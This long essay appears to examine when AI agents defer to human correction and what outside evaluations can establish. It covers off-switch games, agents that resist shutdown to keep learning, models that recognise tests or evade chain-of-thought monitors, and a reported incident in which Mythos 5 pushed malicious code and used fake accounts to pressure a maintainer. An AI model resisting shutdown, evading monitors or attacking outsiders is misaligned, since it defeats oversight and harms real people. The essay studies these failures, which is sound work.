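*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied the simplest case. A robot has a plan and can carry it out at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. If the robot carries out the plan, both receive whatever the plan is worth to the human. Otherwise, both receive zero.

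Suppose the agent thinks its plan is worth +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the human always knows whether the plan is good, she will stop it when it is bad, so leaving the decision to her is worth 0.9, which is 0.1 more than acting at once.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an agent never loses by letting a perfectly rational human decide whether to switch it off, and that it strictly gains if it thinks its plan could be either good or bad. This result depends on the human's choice carrying information about the plan. If the agent thought she pressed the switch at random, it would have no reason to defer to her.

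Real people make mistakes. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, the value of deferring is

0.9 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × e = 0.9 − e

If an agent is 90 percent sure that its plan is good, and a good plan gains 1 while a bad one loses 1, acting without asking has an expected value of 0.8. Letting a human approve or stop the plan has an expected value of 0.9 − e, where e is the chance that the human decides wrongly. This is at least 0.8 only if e is at most 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, then, the agent defers only if it thinks the human is no more likely to be wrong than it is. If a bad plan would lose 5 instead of 1, the limit on e rises to about 36 percent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends this analysis to any beliefs the agent might have and any pattern of human error.

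Sometimes the agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. But suppose the agent believes that e is 0.2 when the human in fact never errs. It expects only 0.7 from deferring, so it acts. Even if the human shouts "stop" first, the agent thinks she is only four times as likely to do so for a bad plan as for a good one. Its probability that the plan is bad rises from 10 to 31 percent, which still leaves the plan with a positive expected value, so the agent carries on and calculates that it was correct to override her.

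Experience may not change the agent's mind. It expects the person reviewing its plans to object to 26 percent of them: 8 percent because they are bad and she notices, and 18 percent because they are good and she is mistaken. If 26 percent of the plans are actually bad and she catches every one, she objects exactly as often as the agent expected. If the agent sees only her objections, and not how the plans turn out, its predictions are perfectly calibrated even though it is wrong about why she objects.

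### Why an agent might not defer

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that a small doubt about a human's answer can be enough to make an AI act without asking. In its example, an assistant named Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, while asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice is infallible. But her answer could be misleading because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her. If the chance of that is more than about 1.2 percent, Rob does better by not asking.

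The limit depends heavily on Rob's prior. If Rob instead starts with an even spread from −40 to 60, the limit is about 31 percent. Neth considers this a serious problem for the approach. The off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, but now they have to specify the right prior over those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

Neth also questions whether agents will want to learn about people's preferences at all. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that an agent never expects free information to make it worse off, provided that it maximises expected utility and is certain it will update by Bayes' rule. Agents can prefer not to know if they give extra weight to the worst case, represent their beliefs by a set of priors, or think they might update incorrectly. A realistic agent should think it might update incorrectly, because exact Bayesian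 updating is often computationally intractable.

This objection is weaker in the simplest version of the game. If the human never errs and her decision takes effect automatically, deferring turns out at least as well as acting or switching off, whatever the plan is worth, so even a very cautious agent has no reason to refuse to defer. Neth notes that aversion to information matters when the agent hears the human's answer and then makes its own choice.

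Neth argues that even if agents still defer in nearly all cases, a single failure could be irreversible. Neth adds that we can't assume failures will be rare, because people often mislead others about their preferences.

### A fault in the agent's own model

Uncertainty about what people want also doesn't help if the agent is uncertain about the wrong things. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which the human's preferences depend on a number θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. One system in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so the system values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

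The faulty system doesn't know θ and tries to learn it from the human's instructions. But it thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, which is better than the safe action in both cases. No instruction can therefore change what it does. In 5 percent of cases, the system is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. Even if she earned the maximum of 2 in all other cases, her average would be

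0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6

An off switch doesn't help if the system decides for itself whether to obey it. The theorem about rational humans doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the agent's beliefs about the human's payoff are correct.

If the designers force the system to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action, shut the system down if it disobeys, and earn 0.9 on average. But the faulty system may find a way to avoid situations where the switch works. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be small enough for people to verify and should work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates deference from uncertainty by ranking safety objectives strictly above the agent's task.

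An agent could try to test its model of the human before relying on it. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are imperfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can do better than one that follows their literal orders. The paper also examines ways to detect when the robot's model is wrong. In one, the robot obeys every order at first and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying permanently.

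Carey describes a robot that passes this test but then does the wrong thing. Its model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human always orders the good one, and the robot predicts this perfectly because it doesn't distinguish the two. Once the trial period is over, it performs the bad one every time. If the good action were shutting down, the robot would pass the test and then ignore every order to shut down. Like the coin-watcher, it can't detect an error that depends on a distinction missing from its hypotheses.

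An agent can resist correction even if its list of goals includes the right one and its code has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a robot that helps a person build a shape from blocks. Two blocks are in place, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot assigns an 80 percent probability to the goal of one at the side and one on top.

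If the person puts a block at the side, the odds on the true goal only double, from 1:4 to 1:2, because that move is certain under the true goal and has a probability of one half under the other. The robot still thinks the wrong shape is more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes that shape. If the person had put a block on top instead, this would only have confirmed the robot's mistaken belief. Nothing the person does can correct the robot if its initial probability for the wrong shape is above two thirds.

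Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot assume that the person chooses actions partly to send it a message. The person can then show the robot the true goal by placing a block at the side, whatever the robot believed at the start. This lets the person correct the robot, as long as its list of possible goals contains the right one and it reads the message as the person meant it.

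### When the agent has learned all it can

Yudkowsky objects that even a well-functioning agent will eventually stop deferring to people, a problem he calls fully updated deference. As the off-switch game shows, the more the agent learns about what people want, the less it has to gain from asking them.

| Agent's probability that its plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to someone who never errs | Highest error rate at which it defers |
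|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.1% |

This can be harmful because an agent whose prior leaves out the truth still grows more confident, as the coin-watcher did.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the argument with an agent that has three theories: that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. All three are wrong. The agent starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers rush to switch it off. The agent concludes that they don't want blue paperclips, which leaves two theories. If it picks one and acts on it, it expects to achieve half of what is possible. If it thinks that people left to themselves would achieve 60 percent, it would rather be switched off than guess.

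But the agent can do better by avoiding being switched off, studying people until it knows which of the two theories is right, and then acting on that theory. It expects this to achieve nearly 100 percent. Because it expects to eventually know enough to act alone, it has a reason to resist being switched off now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the only source of information about the plan. If the robot could learn about the plan in other ways, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and decide for itself.

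In an exchange that the essay reports, Russell replied to Yudkowsky that an agent could become certain of such an absurd goal only if somebody had given it a prior that excluded everything else. He also objected that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the agent should ask first unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, for example because it doesn't use scarce resources. Yudkowsky answered that the agent can stop deferring without being certain. It does so once it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, and it then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anybody currently knows how to write.

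The essay concludes that they disagree about whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. The answer depends partly on how much people's behaviour reveals about their values.

### Behaviour fits any set of values

Suppose an agent watches someone choose cake over salad at every lunch. The agent aims to promote what the person really values, and it considers four explanations for the choice.

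| What the person values | How the person chooses | Predicted choice | What the agent should serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Picks what they value most | Cake | Cake |
| Salad | Picks what they value least | Cake | Salad |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Cake | Either |
| Health, and so salad | Gives in to temptation | Cake | Salad |

All four explanations give every observed choice a probability of one, so by Bayes' rule, observing a thousand more lunches would not change their probabilities. The agent can therefore predict every lunch perfectly and still never learn what to serve, even if the correct explanation is among those it considers.

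Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove the general result. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person values, and a planner p, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The agent sees only the resulting behaviour π, where

p(R) = π

For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour given that reward function. This is trivial to prove, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any set of values. Whatever the agent does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the evidence.

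Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here, even with the universal prior's preference for short programs. Given a program for the person's behaviour, a few more instructions are enough to describe them as valuing nothing and acting from habit, or as valuing doing exactly what they do. Reversing both the values and the planner also takes very little code, so describing a person as trying to get what they want is about as simple as describing them as wanting the opposite and always failing.

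A realistic explanation has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's values would have to separate this effect from what they think each item is worth. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this requires information beyond the person's behaviour, so the realistic explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. They don't prove this, and their whole argument about simplicity assumes a reasonable programming language. But it would be surprising if the shortest description of a person's behaviour happened to separate their values from their mistakes.

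People judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what someone is likely to want and what counts as a mistake. An agent could use these assumptions too, but somebody would have to supply them.

### What reward learning can identify

Since then, researchers have studied how much an agent can learn if it is given assumptions about how people choose. Inference from behaviour can work very well. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved its recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. The assumption in this case, that people usually take routes they like, is fairly safe.

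*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses the three standard models of how people choose, one in which they choose perfectly and two in which they make particular kinds of random error. Under the two models with random error, a person's behaviour determines the reward function well enough for use in the same environment. If the environment changes, the learned function may no longer lead to good behaviour under any of the three models. Observing the person in several environments can reduce this kind of ambiguity, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem can remain.

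Skalse and Abate also found that small errors in the assumptions can cause large errors in the learned values. One such assumption is the discount factor, which sets how much less people value a reward when it comes later. Suppose a person values each reward 1 percent less for every day of delay, but the agent assumes 2 percent. The agent then can't tell whether visiting a shop also brings a bonus of 1,000 points today and a penalty of 1,020.41 tomorrow, because under its assumption the two cancel out. For the person, they add up to a loss of about 10 points. If the visit is otherwise worth 1 point, the agent could conclude that the person benefits from it when they actually lose about 9 points, and larger bonuses and penalties would make the error larger. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that such errors are typical.

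People who are still learning are harder to interpret. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that an agent that knows only that a person's choices are improving in the long run can generally identify the person's preferred action in each situation, but not how they rank the others. The agent can infer more if it makes stronger assumptions about how the person learns.

Biased perception can make it impossible to tell a person's bias from the facts of their situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li et al., 2026) models a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results. Suppose a diner enjoys half of her meals at a restaurant but remembers one in five of the bad ones as good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner at a restaurant where 60 percent of the meals are good. An observer who sees only where she eats, and who initially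 thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she is biased, will still think the chance is 30 percent after any number of visits. In the most extreme case, the diner remembers every good meal as bad and every bad one as good, and her choices match those of an unbiased diner in a world where the quality of every restaurant is reversed.

Biechy and colleagues show that an experiment can sometimes distinguish a biased diner from an unbiased one. The observer arranges a long run of bad meals at the diner's favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner will stop going, but one with strong confirmation bias will keep going, because the more confident she is in the restaurant, the more likely she is to remember a bad meal as good. The experiment can detect only some kinds of bias, since a diner who always recognises a bad meal but overlooks some good ones will stop going too. It also works only because the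 observer has made sure the meals are bad and doesn't have to infer this from the diner's behaviour.

### Is deference needed if the values are right?

Some defenders of value learning accept that the agent will stop deferring to people but deny that this is a problem. They argue that if the agent's prior includes people's true values and it learns them, it will do what people want and will refuse to be switched off only when switching it off would be bad for them. On their view, such an agent is safe even though people can't correct it.

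This reply is right but incomplete, because it leaves the prior and the model of human error unexamined. As the cake example shows, the agent's hypotheses must include the truth, and the evidence must also favour it over the alternatives. The reply also assumes that people's values have the form of a utility function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether the person has one. If some human values can't be compared on a single scale, no hypothesis on the agent's list is true.

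Russell doesn't require the prior to include the exact truth. He argues that if the agent settles on a goal that gives people 99.9 percent of what they could have had, they will probably still be much better off than they would be without its help. He is clearly right if the error is measured, as he measures it, by how much people lose. But he doesn't examine whether a nearly correct prior and model of human choice lead to a nearly correct goal, and Skalse and Abate's results show that this isn't guaranteed.

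Another reply is that a capable agent would notice if people were terrified of what it was doing. If every hypothesis it was considering gave such alarm a one-in-a-billion chance, the agent should suspect that it was missing one and look for it before going further. Some robots already do something similar. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), a robot estimates how well any of its candidate goals explains what a person is doing. If none explains it well, the robot's confidence falls and it spreads its probability evenly over the candidates.

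This is probably the most useful of the replies, because it gives the agent a way to respond to errors in its list of goals. Bayes' rule alone would not make it respond, so the designers have to add the alarm. The alarm also depends on the agent's model of human error. An agent that thinks people panic for no reason one time in twenty won't find their panic very surprising. If it attributes all their protests to a single misconception, it will learn nothing from the tenth protest that it didn't learn from the first. The alarm also won't go off if a wrong goal explains the behaviour well, as it does for the person who eats cake.

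Christiano, commenting on the dispute, said that uncertainty about values doesn't by itself keep an agent correctable once it has updated on all the evidence. Designers still need a learning procedure that would reach the right values with unlimited data. Many researchers think such a procedure is very difficult to find, and they want agents that accept correction so that they don't have to find it first. Christiano takes fully updated deference to show that uncertainty about values doesn't let them postpone that problem, but he doesn't conclude that value learning must fail.

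Christiano added that people could still be optimistic if they thought the limit of full updating was far off. He said Russell hopes that cognitive science can keep up with AI, so that the best available model of human values is always good enough to act on. Christiano found this mostly plausible if the approach only has to work for a short time, or if AI systems do much of the cognitive science. The approach doesn't explain how anyone would know that the current model was good enough. The agent would use that same model to answer the question, so people would need another way to judge the model.

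## What can an outside check establish, and what must it assume?

An agent that learns values from behaviour can be confidently wrong about whatever behaviour doesn't reveal. Other kinds of measurement have the same weakness, and for some of them we can work out exactly which questions the data can't answer. *Priors learned from legacy reconstructions inherit undetectable overconfidence* (Siahkoohi and Alemohammad, 2026) does this for imaging methods that use indirect measurements to reconstruct something hidden, such as underground rock or the inside of a patient's body.

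### Two parcels on one scale

Suppose a warehouse weighs parcels in pairs. The scale shows each pair's total weight but not the difference between the two parcels, so 5 and 5 kilograms give the same reading as 3 and 7. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad use the term "blind subspace" for the directions in which the unknown can vary without affecting the measurements.

The warehouse's old software assumes that the difference between the two weights is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, and it draws a plausible pair of weights for each reading. The true standard deviation is 2 kilograms. The warehouse later trains a neural network on an archive of these reconstructed pairs and uses the network as a prior learned from data. Researchers do much the same in seismic and medical imaging, where they can rarely observe the truth directly.

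Let ρ(x) be the probability that the old software gave to a pair of weights x before any reading, and ρ(y) the probability it gave to a reading y. With enough data, a prior fitted to the archive approaches

q(x) = ρ(x) × the average, over real readings, of p(y given x) / ρ(y)

This is one step of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for improving a distribution's fit to data, so the new prior fits the readings at least as well as the old assumption did. But the second factor depends only on the total weight, so it is the same for 5 and 5 as for 3 and 7, and the odds between them don't change. The software's assumption made the even split about 3,000 times as likely, when it is really about 7 times as likely, and the network learns the same wrong odds. Repeating the process with new readings from the same scale doesn't correct them, because it multiplies both probabilities by the same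 number again.

Most real archives keep only the best reconstruction of each case. Here that would always be two equal parcels, so a prior that fitted the archive perfectly would assign probability 1 to every pair being equal.

No one can detect the error from the readings. Another warehouse with the same totals, whose differences really did have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram, would get scale readings with exactly the same distribution. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that when nothing else limits the unknown, any method that computes intervals of finite average width from the measurements and the archive will, for some truth that fits the data, produce intervals that almost always miss it. Outside facts can help. For example, weights can't be negative, so two weights that total 10 kilograms can differ by at most 10 kilograms.

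If the prior has the right centre, its intervals contain the true difference with probability

coverage = 2Φ(z × prior's spread / true spread) − 1

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The network's spread is half the true one, which gives 2Φ(0.98) − 1, or about 67 percent. If the prior's centre is also wrong by 2 kilograms, coverage falls to 47 percent.

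With enough readings, a scale that responded very slightly to the difference would reveal the error. But each time the scale's sensitivity halves, the minimum number of readings needed to detect a wrong spread grows 16-fold.

### Why any prior passes a simulation

Statisticians often test this kind of software with simulation-based calibration, which works as follows.

1. Draw a "true" value from the prior.
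2. Simulate a measurement of it.
3. Compute the posterior and draw samples from it.
4. Record where the "true" value ranks among the samples, and repeat many times. If all is well, every rank comes up equally often.

The simulated differences for the parcels come from the network's own prior, so they have a standard deviation of 1 kilogram and the network's 95 percent intervals contain 95 percent of them. *Testing whether a Learning Procedure is Calibrated* (Cockayne, Graham and colleagues, 2022) shows that Bayesian inference is always calibrated when the prior generates the test cases and the model of the measurement is correct. It also shows that a procedure that ignores the data and returns the prior unchanged is calibrated in this sense.

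The test can find programming errors and poor approximations because they distort the ranks. But it measures whether a prior agrees with its own posterior. The coin-watcher would pass it too, because it would simulate coins with fixed biases and almost never produce a long alternating sequence.

### Seismic waves and groundwater

Siahkoohi and Alemohammad tested their theory on two simulated problems so that they would know the true answers. One was seismic imaging, which reconstructs underground structures from reflected waves, and the other was inferring underground conditions from groundwater sensors. For each problem, they trained one prior on an archive of single-best reconstructions and a control prior on true examples.

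In the groundwater problem's blind directions, which the sensors did not register, the archive-trained prior's intervals contained the truth much less often than their stated rate at every confidence level. The control's intervals contained it about as often as stated. In the directions the sensors did register, the two priors performed similarly.

The seismic shortfall was smaller than the groundwater one and appeared only from the middle confidence levels upward, while the control's intervals were too wide. This fits the theory, because the seismic measurements register the "blind" directions weakly, whereas the groundwater measurements miss some directions completely. Replacing the blind directions with an equal number chosen without regard to how well the waves reached them removed the difference between the two seismic priors. The shortfall therefore came from what the instrument misses.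 These experiments used synthetic truths, and the theory is exact only for directions that the instrument misses entirely.

### Nine reference truths

The repair requires some reference truths, which are cases whose correct answer somebody knows independently of the system being checked. Suppose the warehouse weighs both parcels separately for nine pairs that it kept out of the archive. For each pair, it computes a score:

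score = |true difference − prior's best guess| / prior's spread

Suppose the nine scores range from 0.3 to 3.7. If the tenth pair is like the others, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the ten, so it has a one in ten chance of being the highest. The warehouse can therefore report a 90 percent interval of the prior's best guess plus or minus 3.7 times its spread, which is 3.7 kilograms here. The network's own 90 percent interval is plus or minus 1.64 kilograms.

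This method is called split-conformal prediction. With k references and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the score at position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. A finite 90 percent interval requires at least nine references, and a finite 95 percent interval requires at least 19. With fewer references, the method returns an infinite interval instead of a wrong one.

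The intervals are guaranteed to miss no more often than stated, whatever the prior, but a bad prior makes them wider. On the groundwater problem, the corrected intervals had about the right coverage for both priors. The archive-trained prior needed a large correction, while the control needed almost none.

The 90 percent coverage is an average over possible sets of references as well as over new cases. With nine references, there is about a 13 percent chance that the interval will cover less than 80 percent of future pairs. That chance falls below 1 percent with 99 references.

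References can also test the prior directly. If the true spread in one blind direction is twice the reported one, seven exact references will reveal this 80 percent of the time, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Detecting a true spread 20 percent wider than reported takes 91 references, and detecting one 5 percent wider takes nearly 1,300. These numbers assume normal distributions but don't depend on the instrument, so seven references work as well in a completely blind direction as in a poorly measured one.

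The method assumes that the references are exchangeable with the cases of interest, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Suppose staff weigh only the parcels they can lift, and the differences vary twice as much among the heavier ones. By the coverage formula, a 90 percent interval based on many light parcels would contain the true difference for only 59 percent of the heavy ones, and no calculation on the light parcels would reveal this.

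### Reference truths for AI systems

Tests of AI models also miss some differences, because two models can behave identically in every test but differently in use. Testers need cases that resemble real use and whose answers the model could not have learned in training.

*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test called Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. Because the results are unpublished, the model can't have memorised them. But results from one academic may resemble each other more than they resemble other academics' results, so 21 results from seven people can be weaker evidence of how well the model would do on results from new laboratories than 21 results from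 21 people.

Novelty also mattered in a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI reports that its Astra model scored 100 percent on the existing benchmark, ExploitBench. The company was concerned that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Using newer flaws serves the same purpose as keeping the nine pairs of parcels out of the archive.

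Testers can also draw their cases from actual use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes forecasts of misbehaviour from deployments simulated with the company's internal traffic from its coding agent, Codex. This makes the tests more closely resemble real use within the company, but outside customers may use the agent differently. In a later addition to the card, OpenAI cautions that not having observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

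### When the model recognises the test

An AI model may recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. If this changes its behaviour, the test cases are no longer exchangeable with real ones, however carefully the testers chose them.

Suppose a model does something harmful in 30 percent of the cases it takes to be real, and never in cases it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, the testers observe a rate of 3 percent. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 99 percent, they observe 0.3 percent, even though the successor is no safer in use.

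OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's abilities and risks, lists among its main findings that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviews the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, expects later Astra models always to recognise evaluations unless OpenAI changes course.

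Counting how often a model mentions being tested may also understate its awareness. OpenAI calls reasoning about oversight or feedback outside the task "metagaming", and warns that it may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

More generally, any check becomes less informative once developers train a model against it, as over-optimisation against reward models showed.

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that it might become more concerned if future models showed far fewer problems, because they could have learned to evade detection. It thinks ordinary testing before release can't rule this out, since doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems.

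### What a model says about harm and what it does

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well AI models can attack computer systems. It asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that this caused no real-world harm.

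Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was a real person. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and had no part in the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulated environment or asked it about the situation.

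With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it did so in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models. Even so, a tester who judged these models by their answers would have been badly misled about their actions. Good results on direct questions do not automatically carry over to long, difficult tasks, or the reverse.

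Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios of the same type. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason the models gave for stopping short.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
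| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell the two apart.

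Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that they were being tested for alignment, which is whether a model acts as people intend. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore can't say how much of the improvement is real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might have been more careful with real people than it was in the test. The researchers left it out of the first experiment for this reason.

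Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat a model's attacks as important evidence even when the model says its targets are simulated. Testers can't safely dismiss every such attack, because Mythos 5 said the same about a real person who maintained a project. The researchers could recognise this mistake only because they knew the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 had often inferred that he was an AI agent because his project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would also have that file.

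### When people can't judge the answer

Conformal prediction needs reference questions with known answers, but developers increasingly want to use AI on questions that people can't answer or check. The reference questions then have to be easier, and nothing guarantees that a model's errors on them resemble its errors on the harder questions.

In some cases the answer becomes available later. Bio-Probe used experiments that academics had already run, but the same test would work with experiments that nobody had run yet. Testers can also construct a problem around an answer they already know, for example by hiding a flaw in a large program and asking a model to find it. Or they can try out a method for judging answers by having non-experts use it in a field where experts know the truth, and seeing how often the non-experts are right. Each approach uses substitutes for the missing references,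 and testers must assume that the substitutes are similar enough. A flaw that a tester invented may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

Without a reference, a tester can at least identify which conclusions the evidence doesn't support. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad propose a report, computed from the instrument alone, that classifies each quantity as resolved, blind or mixed. For the parcels, the total weight is resolved and the difference is blind. The weight of the left parcel is mixed, because it is half the total plus half the difference. The report shows which intervals depend on the prior, but it doesn't correct the prior.

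Nobody has an exact description of what a test of an AI model can detect, so testers can't compute what the test will miss. They can still list situations that no test has covered, such as tasks that last for months, and decline to draw conclusions about them.

### Who checks the evaluator?

An outside check also relies on assumptions. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad acknowledge that nobody can verify that references are exchangeable with the cases of interest. They argue that relying on this assumption is still progress, because it is a single explicit assumption about a small set of cases, which people can document, dispute and revise. The network's assumption about the parcels was hidden in an archive, and many of its users might not have known about it.

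The institute's study also relied on judgments that could be wrong. Opus 5, one of the eight AI models being tested, ran the 100 scenarios. The researchers decided which 15 kinds of justification to count as clearly invalid. They relied heavily on the models' chains of thought and answers to questions, and they say it is unclear how to verify either.

So the regress doesn't end, but a check can be useful without being beyond question. Roxanne, who tested her fuel gauge against itself, could have checked the tank with a dipstick. The dipstick might also be inaccurate, but a fault in the gauge wouldn't affect it, so agreement between the two would be evidence that the gauge was right.

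A second scale can reveal the difference between the parcels' weights if it weighs only the left one, but not if it weighs both together, however accurate it is. Siahkoohi and Alemohammad prove that when someone reconstructs each case from several instruments together, only the directions that all of the instruments miss stay fixed at the old assumption. The instruments have to measure the same cases, because pooling separate archives, each made with a different scale, doesn't give the same correction.

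Using several evaluators to check an AI model helps most when they miss different faults. Suppose two evaluators each miss 20 percent of serious faults. If their misses are independent, together they miss only 4 percent. If 15 percent of the faults are undetectable to both, together they miss at least 15 percent, and adding a third evaluator with the same limitation would barely reduce that share. Shared errors limit ensembles of reward models in the same way.

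The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses of the July incident on the same day, after sharing and discussing their findings. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The institute has no product to defend, but it says that to explain the models' behaviour with confidence it would need to know how they were trained, which Anthropic knows.

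The institute is also giving METR the transcripts for an independent review. METR may find mistakes in how the other two interpreted them, but it can't learn from the transcripts what Mythos 5 would have done in situations that nobody tested.
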